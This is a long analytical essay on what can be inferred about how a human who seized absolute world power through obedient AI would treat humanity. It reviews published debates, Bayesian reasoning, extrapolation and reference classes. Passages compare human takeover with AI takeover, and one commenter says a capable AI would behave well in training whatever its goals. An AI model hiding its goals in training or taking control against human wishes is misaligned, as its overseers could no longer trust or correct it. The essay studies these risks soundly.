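# Absolute power without precedent: what can be inferred about how a world conqueror would treat humanity

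## The argument and the people who dispute it

No person has ever ruled the whole world. The largest empires left most of humanity outside their borders, and their rulers relied on soldiers who might mutiny and taxpayers who might hide the harvest. People long used thought experiments to consider what someone would do with power free of these limits. Some researchers now treat this as a practical question, because advanced AI might let one person or a small group gain control of the world (a human takeover), with machines doing the work that every earlier ruler needed people to do. They often compare this with an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes.

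One view is that without a precedent, we have almost nothing to go on. Those who take a harsher view add that past conquerors spared people because they needed them, so a conqueror who needed nobody would spare few.

Four terms recur in the dispute. *Absolute power* is the ability to do as one likes with everyone else, without needing their labour, consent or loyalty or fearing reprisal. A ruler would have it if his machines grew the food, ran the factories and guarded the palace, and he could destroy a city as easily as feed it. *Secure power* is power its holder does not expect to lose. A king with no rival claimant and a peaceful border may have secure power, but it is far from absolute because he still has to persuade his nobles to pay taxes. A *constraint* is anything outside a ruler's own wishes that limits what he does, such as a neighbour's army that deters him from invading. *Dependence*,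 the need for what other people supply, is one kind of constraint. A mine owner who wants ore has to keep his miners fit enough to dig, regardless of how he feels about them.

### An exchange of January 2025

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, compared the values of a person who seizes the world with those of an AI system that does. One reader objected that an AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction. The reader argued that almost no competent human wants to cause human extinction, whereas an AI system that had taken over would plainly not be acting as its makers intended, and nobody could predict what it wanted.

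A sceptic replied that we have no good evidence for the claim about humans, because no human has ever reached that level of power. Most conquerors were sometimes nice because they had practical reasons to get along with other people. The sceptic's example was Hitler, who pursued genocide against other groups but tried to protect his inner circle, whose cooperation he still needed. The sceptic found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better, including AI systems. Even if he had kept a large population of favoured Germans alive, they would have had so little power compared with him that the sceptic saw no great ethical difference from extinction. The sceptic was not reassured that brutal conquerors are mostly indifferent to human life and seldom want people dead for its own sake, because the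 same is true of the "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of an AI system that destroys humanity only because it has another use for the material.

The reader who started the exchange conceded that there will be no direct evidence until somebody takes over the world. But we do know a good deal about what people want. The reader pointed to Maslow's hierarchy, a psychologist's ordering of human needs that starts with food and safety, and argued that people whose physical needs are met mostly want other people to feel and behave in certain ways toward them. A ruler might want people to love him or to cower before him, and either would require leaving some of them alive.

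The sceptic accepted much of this but found little comfort in it, noting that dictators commonly make people cower. The sceptic added that AI systems could be funnier, braver, friendlier and more attractive companions than any human, which would give an uncaring ruler reason enough to replace his human peers. The other side guessed that the desire for human regard is too strong for that, but conceded that people's attachment to chatbots is slight evidence to the contrary.

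By this point the optimist and the sceptic were both guessing about whether a machine can replace a person as company. If the optimist's guess is right, the ruler has a reason to keep some people alive, but not eight billion. A court of ten thousand would supply more admiration than anyone could take in. In the sceptic's scenario for Hitler, the surviving 5% could still come to some 400 million people. A craving for human company is therefore a reason to think extinction less likely, but it does little to ease the fear of mass killing. The optimist did answer the claim that mass killing and extinction are morally alike, by arguing that a terrible world may still change for the better as long as people survive.

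The sceptic also argued that human wants never run out. In a common model, the value of wealth *w* to its owner is the logarithm of *w*. Each further unit adds about 1/*w*, which shrinks as *w* grows but never reaches zero, so a man who owned a galaxy would still gain a little by taking the last village. But if keeping humanity comfortable costs a fixed amount *c*, the same model implies that a ruler with far greater wealth *w* loses only about *c*/*w* in value by paying it, and a very faint goodwill would outweigh that loss. The pessimist's conclusion therefore depends on whether the ruler has any goodwill at all.

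### The same quarrel a year earlier

Cohen and Hutter (2024) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. Their opening argument is that no human has ever gained total control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that did both would therefore be a poor imitation of any human.

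Matthew Barnett agreed with the thesis but thought this argument for it was weak. He wrote that no human has taken total control because none has been able to, which doesn't show what people would be willing to do. He said we have "zero data" on how a person who suddenly acquired such power would act. Vasco Grilo, who had posted the paper for discussion, granted that this was true in a sense. He was still "pretty confident" that the vast majority of humans would not want to cause extinction, because people seek power largely to be praised, and extinction would leave nobody to praise them.

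Barnett answered that he was "pretty confident" of this too, but he denied that thousands of years of history supported the prediction. He considered it an extrapolation, which applies a pattern to conditions outside the range in which anyone has observed it, and he wanted people to hold it less confidently for that reason. His position was much milder than "zero data" sounds.

In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Geoffrey Miller called the argument naive because some people do want extinction or something near it. He listed radical environmentalists who call for voluntary human extinction or a massive cut in population, religious extremists who call for the death of all unbelievers, and racists who want other races gone. Grilo replied that calling for extinction is very different from being willing to bring it about alone. He added that killing six billion unbelievers would be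 terrible but still far from extinction, since the world had only two billion people in 1927. He is right about extinction, but a person who would never end the species might still be willing to kill most of it.

### Three conclusions, and what each one needs

People on both sides of these exchanges slide between three different claims:

- **A.** There is no direct evidence about how a holder of absolute world power would behave, because nobody has observed one.
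- **B.** There is little evidence of any kind about how such a person would behave.
- **C.** Such a person would probably destroy or replace most other people.

Claim A needs only the fact that no one has held such power, and nobody in these debates disputes it.

Getting from there to "little evidence of any kind" requires a further premise, that people's behaviour under constraint reveals little about how they would behave without it. There is plenty of indirect evidence, meaning observations of other cases that bear on the question through some shared cause. Officials with unchecked authority over a province and laboratory volunteers who can take a stranger's money without penalty are not world rulers, but they too have human minds. Someone who holds B has to show that all such cases are too weak, or too distorted by the constraints that remained, to count for much. That may be true, but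 it is a claim about human behaviour, and the lack of precedent does not establish it.

Claim C needs two more premises. The first is that dependence on other people, rather than their own wishes, restrained past rulers. The second is that a ruler without that dependence would have wishes that led him to get rid of people. The second premise is easy to overlook, but indifference alone does not establish it, because an indifferent ruler has no motive to kill anyone unless he gains something by it, such as land or material he would rather use differently. A defender of C has to say what a person who already owns everything would gain.

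B and C are also hard to reconcile. Someone who thinks we have little evidence of any kind can't justify saying "probably". The Hitler example is indirect evidence, because it infers one ruler's motives from what he did. If it can support a gloomy forecast, similar inferences about other rulers must count too. However, the sceptic of 2025 called mass killing plausible rather than probable, which is about as much as the example can support.

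### Herd and cousin_it

In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer using the name cousin_it published a debate about how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, revising them in response to each other, and still disagreed at the end. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that it follow human morality instead of a master's orders. They disagree about who should control it if it does obey people. Herd thinks control by one person or a small group would be less dangerous than giving everyone an AI system capable of inventing new weapons, while cousin_it would rather spread the power out.

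Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one person gains control of a superintelligent AI system (one far more capable than any human) and keeps it for as long as they want. By "good" he means roughly that the people living in that world would approve of it, as would many of the most thoughtful people alive now. He gives a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person ends up in charge, with truly horrible results.

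Herd argues that history does not directly apply because no past ruler's power was secure or absolute enough to rule out his own death and suffering. Many monarchs could expect torture and death, for themselves and their families, if they fell, and flattering advisers kept them badly informed. Herd blames most of the suffering under past rulers on such fears, along with ignorance and greed, and he expects a loyal superintelligent adviser to remove the causes of all three. The ruler's conduct would then depend on his character, and Herd thinks the great majority of people wish others more good than ill. He expects that character to improve over decades or centuries of safety and honest advice, and so says that secure power "purifies".

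A commenter doubted this last step, arguing that comfort breeds complacency. Few people would expect a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, and meets no difficulty he has not requested, to grow into the best version of himself. Herd answered that his forecast does not need anyone's values to change. A ruler with slightly more goodwill than ill-will could tell his AI system to make life better for people while giving up almost nothing himself. This is the stronger form of his case, and it fits the arithmetic of the logarithm. But his figure of 90–99% seems too confident, because he says himself that the psychological literature supports his thesis only indirectly and that his guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises.

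According to cousin_it, the situation would be historically new, "but not 100% new". Large imbalances of power have existed, and subjects usually fared worse where power was more absolute and less accountable (he contrasts Leopold II's treatment of Belgians with his treatment of the Congolese). A ruler rich enough to provide for humanity with a small part of his wealth might prefer new creatures of his own design, or he might keep some people and discard the rest. A well-meaning ruler could impose his religion or ideology on everybody. Good advice from the AI system would help only if the ruler were willing to hear it, and rulers have always wanted yes-men. If several such rulers competed, cousin_it expects that those who devoted the fewest resources to ordinary people would win. Those rulers would still be constrained by each other, so we can infer little from this last worry about a single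 ruler with no rivals.

Another commenter told Herd that many physically safe people still worry about what others think of them, so even a secure dictator might want to control culture and opinion to keep his standing high. Herd agreed that social anxiety would remain, but thought it far milder than the fear of torture. He suggested that the easiest way to be liked is to give people what they want, though he also noted that the ruler could have his AI system make everyone think highly of him. This matters for the hopeful argument of January 2025, because a ruler's wish to be admired gives him a reason to keep people alive but may not give him a reason to let them think freely.

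Herd and the sceptic of 2025 use the same kind of argument to reach opposite forecasts. The sceptic holds that past conquerors showed mercy because they needed people, so we can infer little from their mercy about what they wanted. Herd makes the same argument about past rulers' cruelty, on the grounds that they were frightened, misinformed or short of money. Both attribute the behaviour that contradicts their forecast to constraint and treat the behaviour that supports it as a sign of character. The sceptic cites Hitler's genocide, while Herd points out that powerful people usually care for their children and pets and attempt some charity. But charity also improves a person's reputation, which is useful to anyone who still depends on others.

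A ruler with absolute and secure power would neither depend on people nor be threatened by them, so he would lose one reason to keep them alive and one reason to kill them. Which loss matters more depends on what people are like, and we can't infer it from the lack of a precedent. cousin_it avoids the selective discounting by extending the historical trend as it stands. But every ruler behind that trend still needed or feared somebody, so it may not continue for a ruler who does neither.

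## What can be inferred when no case has been observed

Nobody has observed a holder of absolute world power, but that alone doesn't mean we have little evidence about such a person. Evidence about an event can come from sources other than earlier events of the same kind. People regularly predict things that have never happened before by studying the causes separately and working out what they will do together.

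### Forecasts of things that had never happened

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict how many people would ride the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway still under construction around San Francisco. He recalled in Access Magazine that his team surveyed people in 1972 and 1973 and interviewed them again in 1975, when the trains were running. Nobody in the first surveys had ridden BART, but they were already choosing among other ways of getting to work. McFadden used those choices to estimate how much people cared about things like time and cost, then worked out what they would do once they could take a train. According to Henderson, he predicted that 6.3% of travellers would use BART, the official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%.

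In *Interview with James Heckman*, Heckman, also an economist, says McFadden and Richard Quandt taught him that statistical models can forecast demand for goods nobody has yet experienced. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) describes another success. Before the US Federal Communications Commission auctioned broadcasting licences in 1994, experimenters tested several auction designs in the laboratory, and the design the commission adopted worked as they expected.

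Many such forecasts fail. BART's own first forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about double the actual 131,400. A writer in Access Magazine (2016) knew of few later forecasts for railways in other cities that came close, even though McFadden's models were available to anyone. But the good and bad forecasts of BART's ridership concerned the same unprecedented event, so the lack of precedent can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

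So A does not entail B, though B might still be true for another reason. McFadden could observe commuters making much the same choice that BART would later give them, but a world ruler's choices may be much less like any we have seen. The behaviour of past rulers may also have had causes from which we can infer little about what they wanted.

### Why sparing useful people reveals so little

A king who needs farmers to feed his army will usually keep them alive, whether he loves them or regards them as livestock. Since a kind king and a calculating one would act alike, we can infer little about a king's motives from how he treats his farmers.

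Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little. Take two hypotheses about a ruler: either he values his subjects' lives, or he spares them only because he needs them. Give each a probability of 50%. Now suppose he spares people whom he needs. A ruler who values their lives would do this with a probability of, say, 0.95 (even kind rulers sometimes panic), and a ruler who merely needs them with a probability of 0.90. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the observed act under it, and then takes the first product as a share of the total:

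(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

The observation has moved us by about one percentage point. Now suppose instead that he spares people who are useless to him and cheap to kill, such as captives too old to work. If he values their lives, the probability of this might be 0.90, and if only need restrains him it might be 0.20:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

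It would take 28 acts of the first kind to shift the odds as far as one act of the second, and more if the acts are not independent evidence. If a king spares the same farmers every spring for the same reason, the twenty-eighth spring adds almost no evidence.

These probabilities are invented, and the 0.20 needs justification. A ruler who doesn't care about the old captives may still leave them alone, because killing them takes some effort and gains him nothing. If the probability that he spares them is 0.80 rather than 0.20, the result drops from 82% to 53%. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the captives were useless and defenceless and the ruler stood to gain by killing them, for example because he wanted their land.

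Such cases can also count against a ruler. With the original figures, the probability that he kills the useless captives is 0.10 if he values their lives and 0.80 if he doesn't, so if he kills them, our confidence that he values them falls from 50% to 11%. It also matters whose lives he spares. A ruler who feeds the useless old people of his own nation has shown that he values his own nation, but he may feel nothing for anyone else.

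The same reasoning limits what we can learn from cruelty. A usurper who murders his young nephew may enjoy killing, or he may fear that the boy's supporters will one day kill him. Either motive makes the murder likely, so we can infer little from it about which one he had. Cruelty to people who threaten nobody and own nothing worth taking is much better evidence of what a ruler wants. One commenter on Davidson argued similarly that a capable enough AI system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward, so we can't infer its goals from how it behaves there.

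B is therefore right about the large part of political history in which rulers were kind to people they needed and cruel to people they feared. But the constraints on power have often lapsed locally. A camp commandant, for example, may have had nothing to gain or fear from his prisoners, though he was a minor figure in his own state. What such people did is evidence about human wishes, and B goes too far if it dismisses that evidence too.

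### How far outside the data a world ruler lies

Even the commandant had superiors, and he had no power outside the camp. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) offers a way to check whether a question is too far from the observed cases to be answered from them.

Suppose that, in a statistical model, each additional year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. The same formula implies that fifty more years would add $50,000, which is implausible, but nothing in the formula marks the point where its predictions stop being believable. The usual margin of error doesn't mark it either, because although it widens farther from the data, its calculation always assumes that the model has the right shape. A straight line and a gentle curve may fit the observed cases equally well but diverge beyond them.

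An inference about a new case is an interpolation if the case falls inside the *convex hull* of the observed cases, and an extrapolation if it falls outside. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, if we plot each case as a dot on a chart and stretch a rubber band around the dots, the hull is everything inside the band.

We can score four imaginary rulers from 0 to 10 on how much they depend on their subjects, how secure their power is, and how much killing they do. Two are raiders who live off plunder and may be killed by their own captains. The other two are settled kings who live on the taxes of loyal subjects. One theory is that rulers kill less the more they need people, so killing equals 10 minus dependence. The other is that they kill less the safer they feel, so killing equals 10 minus security.

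| Ruler | Dependence | Security | Actual killing | "Need" theory | "Fear" theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First raider | 2 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Second raider | 3 | 2 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 |
| First king | 8 | 9 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second king | 9 | 8 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute, secure ruler | 0 | 10 | unknown | 10 | 0 |

Both theories are off by half a point for every observed ruler, so the data don't favor either. But for a ruler who depends on no one and is completely secure, one theory predicts the most killing possible and the other none. This is close to the dispute between cousin_it, who expects subjects to fare worse as power becomes more absolute, and Seth Herd, who blames much past cruelty on fear.

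The four dots form a thin diagonal strip because the rulers who needed people least were also the least secure. A ruler who scored 3 for dependence and 8 for security would lie outside the hull. Each score is within its observed range, but no ruler in the data has both. The absolute ruler lies even farther out, beyond the observed range of both variables.

A better model would not settle the forecast for the absolute ruler, because models that fit all four observed rulers exactly can still give very different forecasts. The average of the two theories fits all four exactly and forecasts a score of 5 for the absolute ruler. The square of the gap between a ruler's two scores, minus 1, is zero for all four observed rulers, because their scores differ by exactly 1, and 99 for the absolute ruler. Adding 0.05 times this quantity to the averaged theory keeps the fit perfect but raises the forecast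 from 5 to 9.95. Subtracting the same amount from the averaged theory also keeps the fit perfect but lowers the forecast to 0.05.

King and Zeng prove a general result of this kind. Take two models, *g*₁ and *g*₂, that agree at the centre of the data, and suppose that neither is steeper than some fixed limit, *L*₁ for the first and *L*₂ for the second. Then for any new case *x*:

|*g*₁(*x*) − *g*₂(*x*)| ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × (distance from *x* to the centre of the data)

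The maximum possible disagreement therefore grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. In the example, both limits are 1 and the absolute ruler is about 7.1 units from the centre, so the theories could differ by as much as 14.2, and they actually differ by 10. The theorem gives only a maximum, so two models may happen to agree far from the data, but the data do not guarantee that they will.

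The problem is common in research on real governments. King and Zeng found that Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 fell outside the hull, because the data included no autocracy otherwise like Canada, while Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 fell inside. They then took 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year, and switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull. Most of these questions about real countries therefore require extrapolation, and a question about a ruler of the whole world certainly does.

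A point can pass the test by lying inside the hull and still have few cases near it, so King and Zeng also measure how much of the data is close by. Two critics, Sambanis and Michaelides, proposed other measures that rely on assumptions about how the data arose. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng concede that their test may be too cautious if those assumptions are true, but observational data can't show whether they are. This concession matters little for the absolute ruler, because nobody has a well-tested formula relating power to killing.

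More importantly, the result depends on which variables we choose. BART lies outside its future passengers' experience if we describe it as a new railway, but it may be quite close to a bus if we describe it by the time and money a journey takes. We can redescribe the ruler's situation in the same way, by asking what he would gain from a particular group of people if they lived, what he would gain if they died, and what they could do to him. Many people with far less power have faced a group that could neither help nor harm them, so this description puts the absolute ruler much closer to cases we have observed. But it omits the size of his domain, how long he rules and the machines that serve him, and anyone who relies on it has to argue that these make little difference.

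*Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, King and Zeng's reply to critics, lists five things researchers can do when their question lies too far from the data: accept and report the uncertainty, collect cases nearer to the question, use theory to choose between models, look for other consequences of the theory closer to the available data, or ask a different question that the data can answer. One critic, James Morrow, had defended the use of theory by citing a college friend who speculated about what the world would look like if light travelled at 30 miles per hour. No one had observed such a world, but the friend could reason from the well-supported theory of relativity. Psychology has no theory of power that is as exact, so the more promising way to learn about a world ruler is to study nearby questions, such as how people treat those they neither need nor fear.

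### Arguing from a shared mechanism

A similar case helps only if whatever caused the behaviour there would also operate in the ruler. The philosopher Daniel Steel examines this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. It causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers found, in mice. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxin, so they needed to know whether humans are more like rats or mice.

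Extrapolating from observed cases to an unobserved one runs into what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good guide to how aflatoxin affects humans, we need to know that it works the same way in both. But if we already knew how it works in humans, we would not need the rats. A sceptic can likewise argue that to know that a camp commandant is a good guide to a world ruler, we would already have to know how a world ruler behaves.

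Steel replies that we don't need to know the whole process in the target. We can learn it in the animal, find the steps at which the two species are most likely to differ, and compare only those. As Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the first stage of breaking down aflatoxin is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second stage mice neutralise the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Researchers learned this partly from human cells in a dish, without giving anyone cancer, and concluded that the rat was the better guide. The most useful step to compare is a late one that every effect has to pass through, because any earlier difference that matters will show up there.

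Absolute power affects other people only through the ruler's decisions about what to order, permit or neglect. This is a reason to compare rulers' decisions rather than death tolls, because past rulers relied on soldiers who could refuse or run away, and an absolute ruler's machines would do neither. The ruler would also still have a human brain, at least at first, and psychologists can already study human brains.

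Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, accepts that Steel's method can work for aflatoxin but doubts that it works for most forecasts. Humans had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. In a forecast, neither the cause nor the effect has yet occurred in the target. Khosrowi's example is handing out free mosquito nets. This reduces malaria where people hang the nets over their beds, but in some places people use them for fishing. If nobody in a region has ever received a net, statistics from that region can't be used to predict what its people would do with one. The same problem applies to a world ruler, because statistics about people without absolute power contain no record of the effects of having it.

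Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately and asking people what they would do. A researcher can check whether the insecticide kills the local mosquitoes, and villagers may know that they would rather have fishing nets. The first approach transfers quite well to a world conqueror, since psychologists can separately study how people respond to flattery or how they treat strangers who can't retaliate. Asking people what they would do with absolute power doesn't work, because people overestimate their own good behaviour, as Khosrowi warns, and almost nobody will say that he would be a tyrant.

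Another difficulty is that absolute power might change the process itself. Steel calls such a change "structure-altering" and takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott. In a Malaysian village, a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Until then they had given feasts for the whole village, paid bonuses after the harvest and eased the rent in bad years, which helped them secure future workers. These customs declined once the landowners no longer needed the workers.

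An observer who understood why the landowners were generous could have predicted the change, although nothing like it had happened in the village before and projecting their past generosity forward would have given the wrong answer. So the example supports the sceptic's suspicion that kindness often depends on need, but undermines the claim that we can't predict what people will do when the need disappears. However, the example concerns feasts and wages, and withdrawing generosity from neighbours is still very far from killing them.

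Russo objects that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results, so a match between two cases may not reveal which mechanism is at work. A volunteer in a laboratory may leave a stranger's money alone because he cares about the stranger, or only because he wants to think well of himself. A ruler who received daily praise from his machines could think well of himself without sparing anyone. By comparing mechanisms, we can therefore infer more about a ruler's first decisions, which he would make with the mind he already had, than about his conduct after a century of absolute power.

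### From little evidence to a bad forecast

Even if B were entirely true, and nothing we have observed bore on the question, claim C, that an absolute ruler would probably destroy or replace most other people, would not follow. Each observation would be equally probable whether the ruler was going to be kind or murderous, so Bayes' rule would leave our starting probability unchanged. If one person put the chance of mass killing at 10% and another put it at 80%, neither would have a reason to change their estimate.

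A defender of C might reply that if we know nothing about what a ruler wants, we should spread our probability evenly over everything he could want, and most possible aims don't involve keeping eight billion people alive. One of Davidson's commenters reasons roughly like this about AI systems, whose goals he expects to be close to random. But the result of an even spread depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "kills most people" and "doesn't", killing most people gets 50%. If we divide them into killing nobody, a few, half, most or all, then killing most or all gets 40%, and splitting any of these in two would change the figure again. For a human ruler the even spread is also plainly wrong, because human aims are not random and we know a good deal about what people tend to want.

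Ignorance doesn't justify confident optimism either. If B were true, Herd would have no grounds for estimating a 90–99% chance of a good outcome, and both he and the pessimists could only give a wide range of possible outcomes.

A wide range may be enough for some purposes. Someone who gives mass killing a 20% chance already has an excellent reason to stop anybody from seizing the world, and doesn't need C. But a wide range isn't enough to show that a human takeover would be better or worse than an AI takeover, because that comparison requires some knowledge of how each would turn out.

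## Reference classes and analogies for a world ruler

To narrow a wide range of estimates, we have to decide which people to compare the ruler with. A life insurer does the same when it estimates an applicant's chance of dying from the death rate among similar people, who are called the *reference class*. But a forty-year-old applicant may also be a smoker, a roofer and a keen runner. Each of those groups has a different death rate, so the insurer needs a further reason to choose one rate over the others.

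### One ruler, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the *reference class problem* its standard form, advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. An insurer may have good figures for forty-year-old smokers but none for forty-year-old smoking roofers who run, so it uses the figures for smokers. Matthew Barnett's "zero data" on people with total control is what we get if we insist on the narrowest class even when it has no reliable statistics. An insurer would also have zero data if it counted only people with an applicant's name and address, but it can still insure him by using figures for a broader class.

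It is harder to use reference classes when someone belongs to two of them and nobody has figures for people who belong to both. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that history records 100 rulers whose power was secure, of whom 10 committed mass killing, and 50 rulers who did not need their subjects' labour, of whom 30 committed mass killing. Five rulers appear on both lists. All five may have been killers, or none of them, so even knowing the separate rates of 10% and 60%, we can only say that the rate among rulers who were both secure and independent is somewhere between 0 and 100%. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could help here and that we should find out more about the overlap. For a world ruler the overlap is empty, and the best we can do is look for people who came close to it on a smaller scale.

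Philosophers usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that a probability is the frequency of an outcome in some class. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the rival views face it as well. The classical view counts equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how we divide them, as it did when we spread probability evenly over a ruler's possible aims. On the propensity view, a probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, so we have to decide which features of the situation belong to the set-up. On the logical view, it measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a conclusion, so it varies with the evidence we include. Subjectivists take it to be a person's degree of confidence. They can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of opinions, but then they can't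 explain why anyone should act on the resulting numbers. If they require opinions to match known frequencies, they have to choose a class again.

Hájek's answer is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that a world ruler would kill most people is then different if we assume he founded an empire by conquest than if we assume he is an ordinary person whose machines obey him. Neither number is the single true one, but Hájek concedes that we still have to decide which to act on. Seth Herd and cousin_it disagree partly because Herd assumes a ruler who is safe and well advised, while cousin_it assumes one who answers to nobody.

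*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) offers a reason why forecasters in other fields cope better. Someone who makes many predictions can use statistical tools to reduce the problem across the whole set, though not to solve it for any one individual. An insurer, for example, can misjudge one applicant and still do well on the next hundred thousand. A permanent takeover of the world would happen only once, so a forecaster would have no such set of predictions to work with.

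People in these debates have compared the ruler, openly or by implication, with at least six groups:

| Class | What it shares with absolute power | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Founders of empires | They seized power over huge populations by their own efforts | They needed soldiers and taxes, and rivals could kill them |
| Modern dictators | They control the police, courts and press of a whole country | They can fall to a coup, and other states limit them |
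| Slaveholders | They could beat or sell people who had almost no redress | They lived off those people's labour and feared revolt |
| Settler governments | They often wanted land and had little use for the people on it | They still lacked the land, whereas an absolute ruler owns everything |
| People who suddenly become rich | They are mostly ordinary people who did not fight for their position | They gain little power over others and still live under the law |
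| Pet owners | They have nearly total power over a creature that can't retaliate | The creature isn't human, and the owner chose it |

The best reference class depends partly on how the takeover happens. A general who fights his way to the top has more in common with founders of empires, while an engineer who finds himself in charge of an obedient AI system has more in common with a lottery winner. The classes also provide different kinds of evidence. Historians can work out how many settler governments killed the people whose land they wanted, but lottery winners don't rule anyone, so we can learn at most whether sudden wealth makes people more or less generous.

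### The quarrel over the "outside view"

A pessimist can choose settler governments from this list, and an optimist can choose pet owners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

He was responding to people who drew a broad lesson from small experiments on planning. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline. They would have forecast better by using this record instead of their plans. Psychologists call forecasting from such a record the *outside view* and reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*.

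The writer taw applied the outside view to the "Singularity", a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence. He grouped belief in it with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and said none of those had ever proved true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped the Singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would pick the origin of life and the point at which human design took over from evolution, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. Whichever forecast came true, people could say afterwards that its reference class was the right one.

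According to Yudkowsky, the outside view works for essays because the next essay differs from the many earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. An absolute ruler would differ from past rulers more than that. Genghis Khan and Stalin had little in common, but each needed an army and had enemies who might kill him, while an absolute ruler would need no army and have no such enemies.

Hanson replied that he had argued with Yudkowsky at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought the two views differed in degree. He said the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are, and that each side should be open about what its concepts leave out and how well they have served other forecasters. Yudkowsky preferred to drop the labels, list the underlying events and see how much they imply about the new case. Both demands are reasonable, and the saying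 that power corrupts satisfies neither well because it leaves out how much past rulers had to fear.

People who agree on a reference class may still disagree about how to use it. In the comments, Hanson suggested that earlier meetings between peoples were the obvious guide to a meeting with aliens. A commenter said those meetings had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why Hanson didn't extrapolate that trend and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Similarly, one forecaster may take the average of past rulers, while another may extrapolate a trend among them beyond any case on record.

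Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the course of AI, wants people to stop using the term "outside view". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he quotes someone who claimed that because nobody has ever seen an "AGI takeoff" (a rapid rise of AI systems to human ability and beyond), we must rely on the outside view to understand one. Kokotajlo answers that this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs. The lack of a precedent likewise makes reference classes less useful for predicting how a world ruler would behave.

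Kokotajlo also found that people apply the term to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that people give the other methods credit that only reference classes have earned. He likes many of these methods and asks only that people name the one they are using. In his terms, cousin_it extrapolates a trend, and the sceptic of January 2025 drew an analogy from one case, Hitler. Herd's remark about pets is also an analogy. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, because the sample may be small and the similarity loose.

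### When an analogy supports a prediction

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes such arguments using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The known similarities between the two cases are the *positive analogy*, and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the first case, such as life in Reid's argument, that may or may not have a counterpart in the second.

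Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to judge an analogy. Sameness of colour among swans follows the same logical rules as sameness of length among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of equal length do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with gathering in groups.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for an argument by analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected in the first case with the feature being predicted, and no known difference between the cases may remove an essential part of the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition too strict. For example, in 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such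 as its colour, crooked path and power to melt metal. He predicted that lightning would also be drawn to metal points, although he knew of no causal link between those features and the attraction.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, sets a looser test with two conditions. The known case must show a *prior association*, an explicit link between the shared features and the predicted one, though the link may be statistical. There must also be a *potential for generalisation*, meaning that we have no compelling reason to think the link would fail in the new case. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Morphine also relieves pain, which gave him the association between the curved tails and pain relief. The two drugs were chemically similar, so he had no reason to think the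 association would fail for meperidine. Tests on animals and then people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller.

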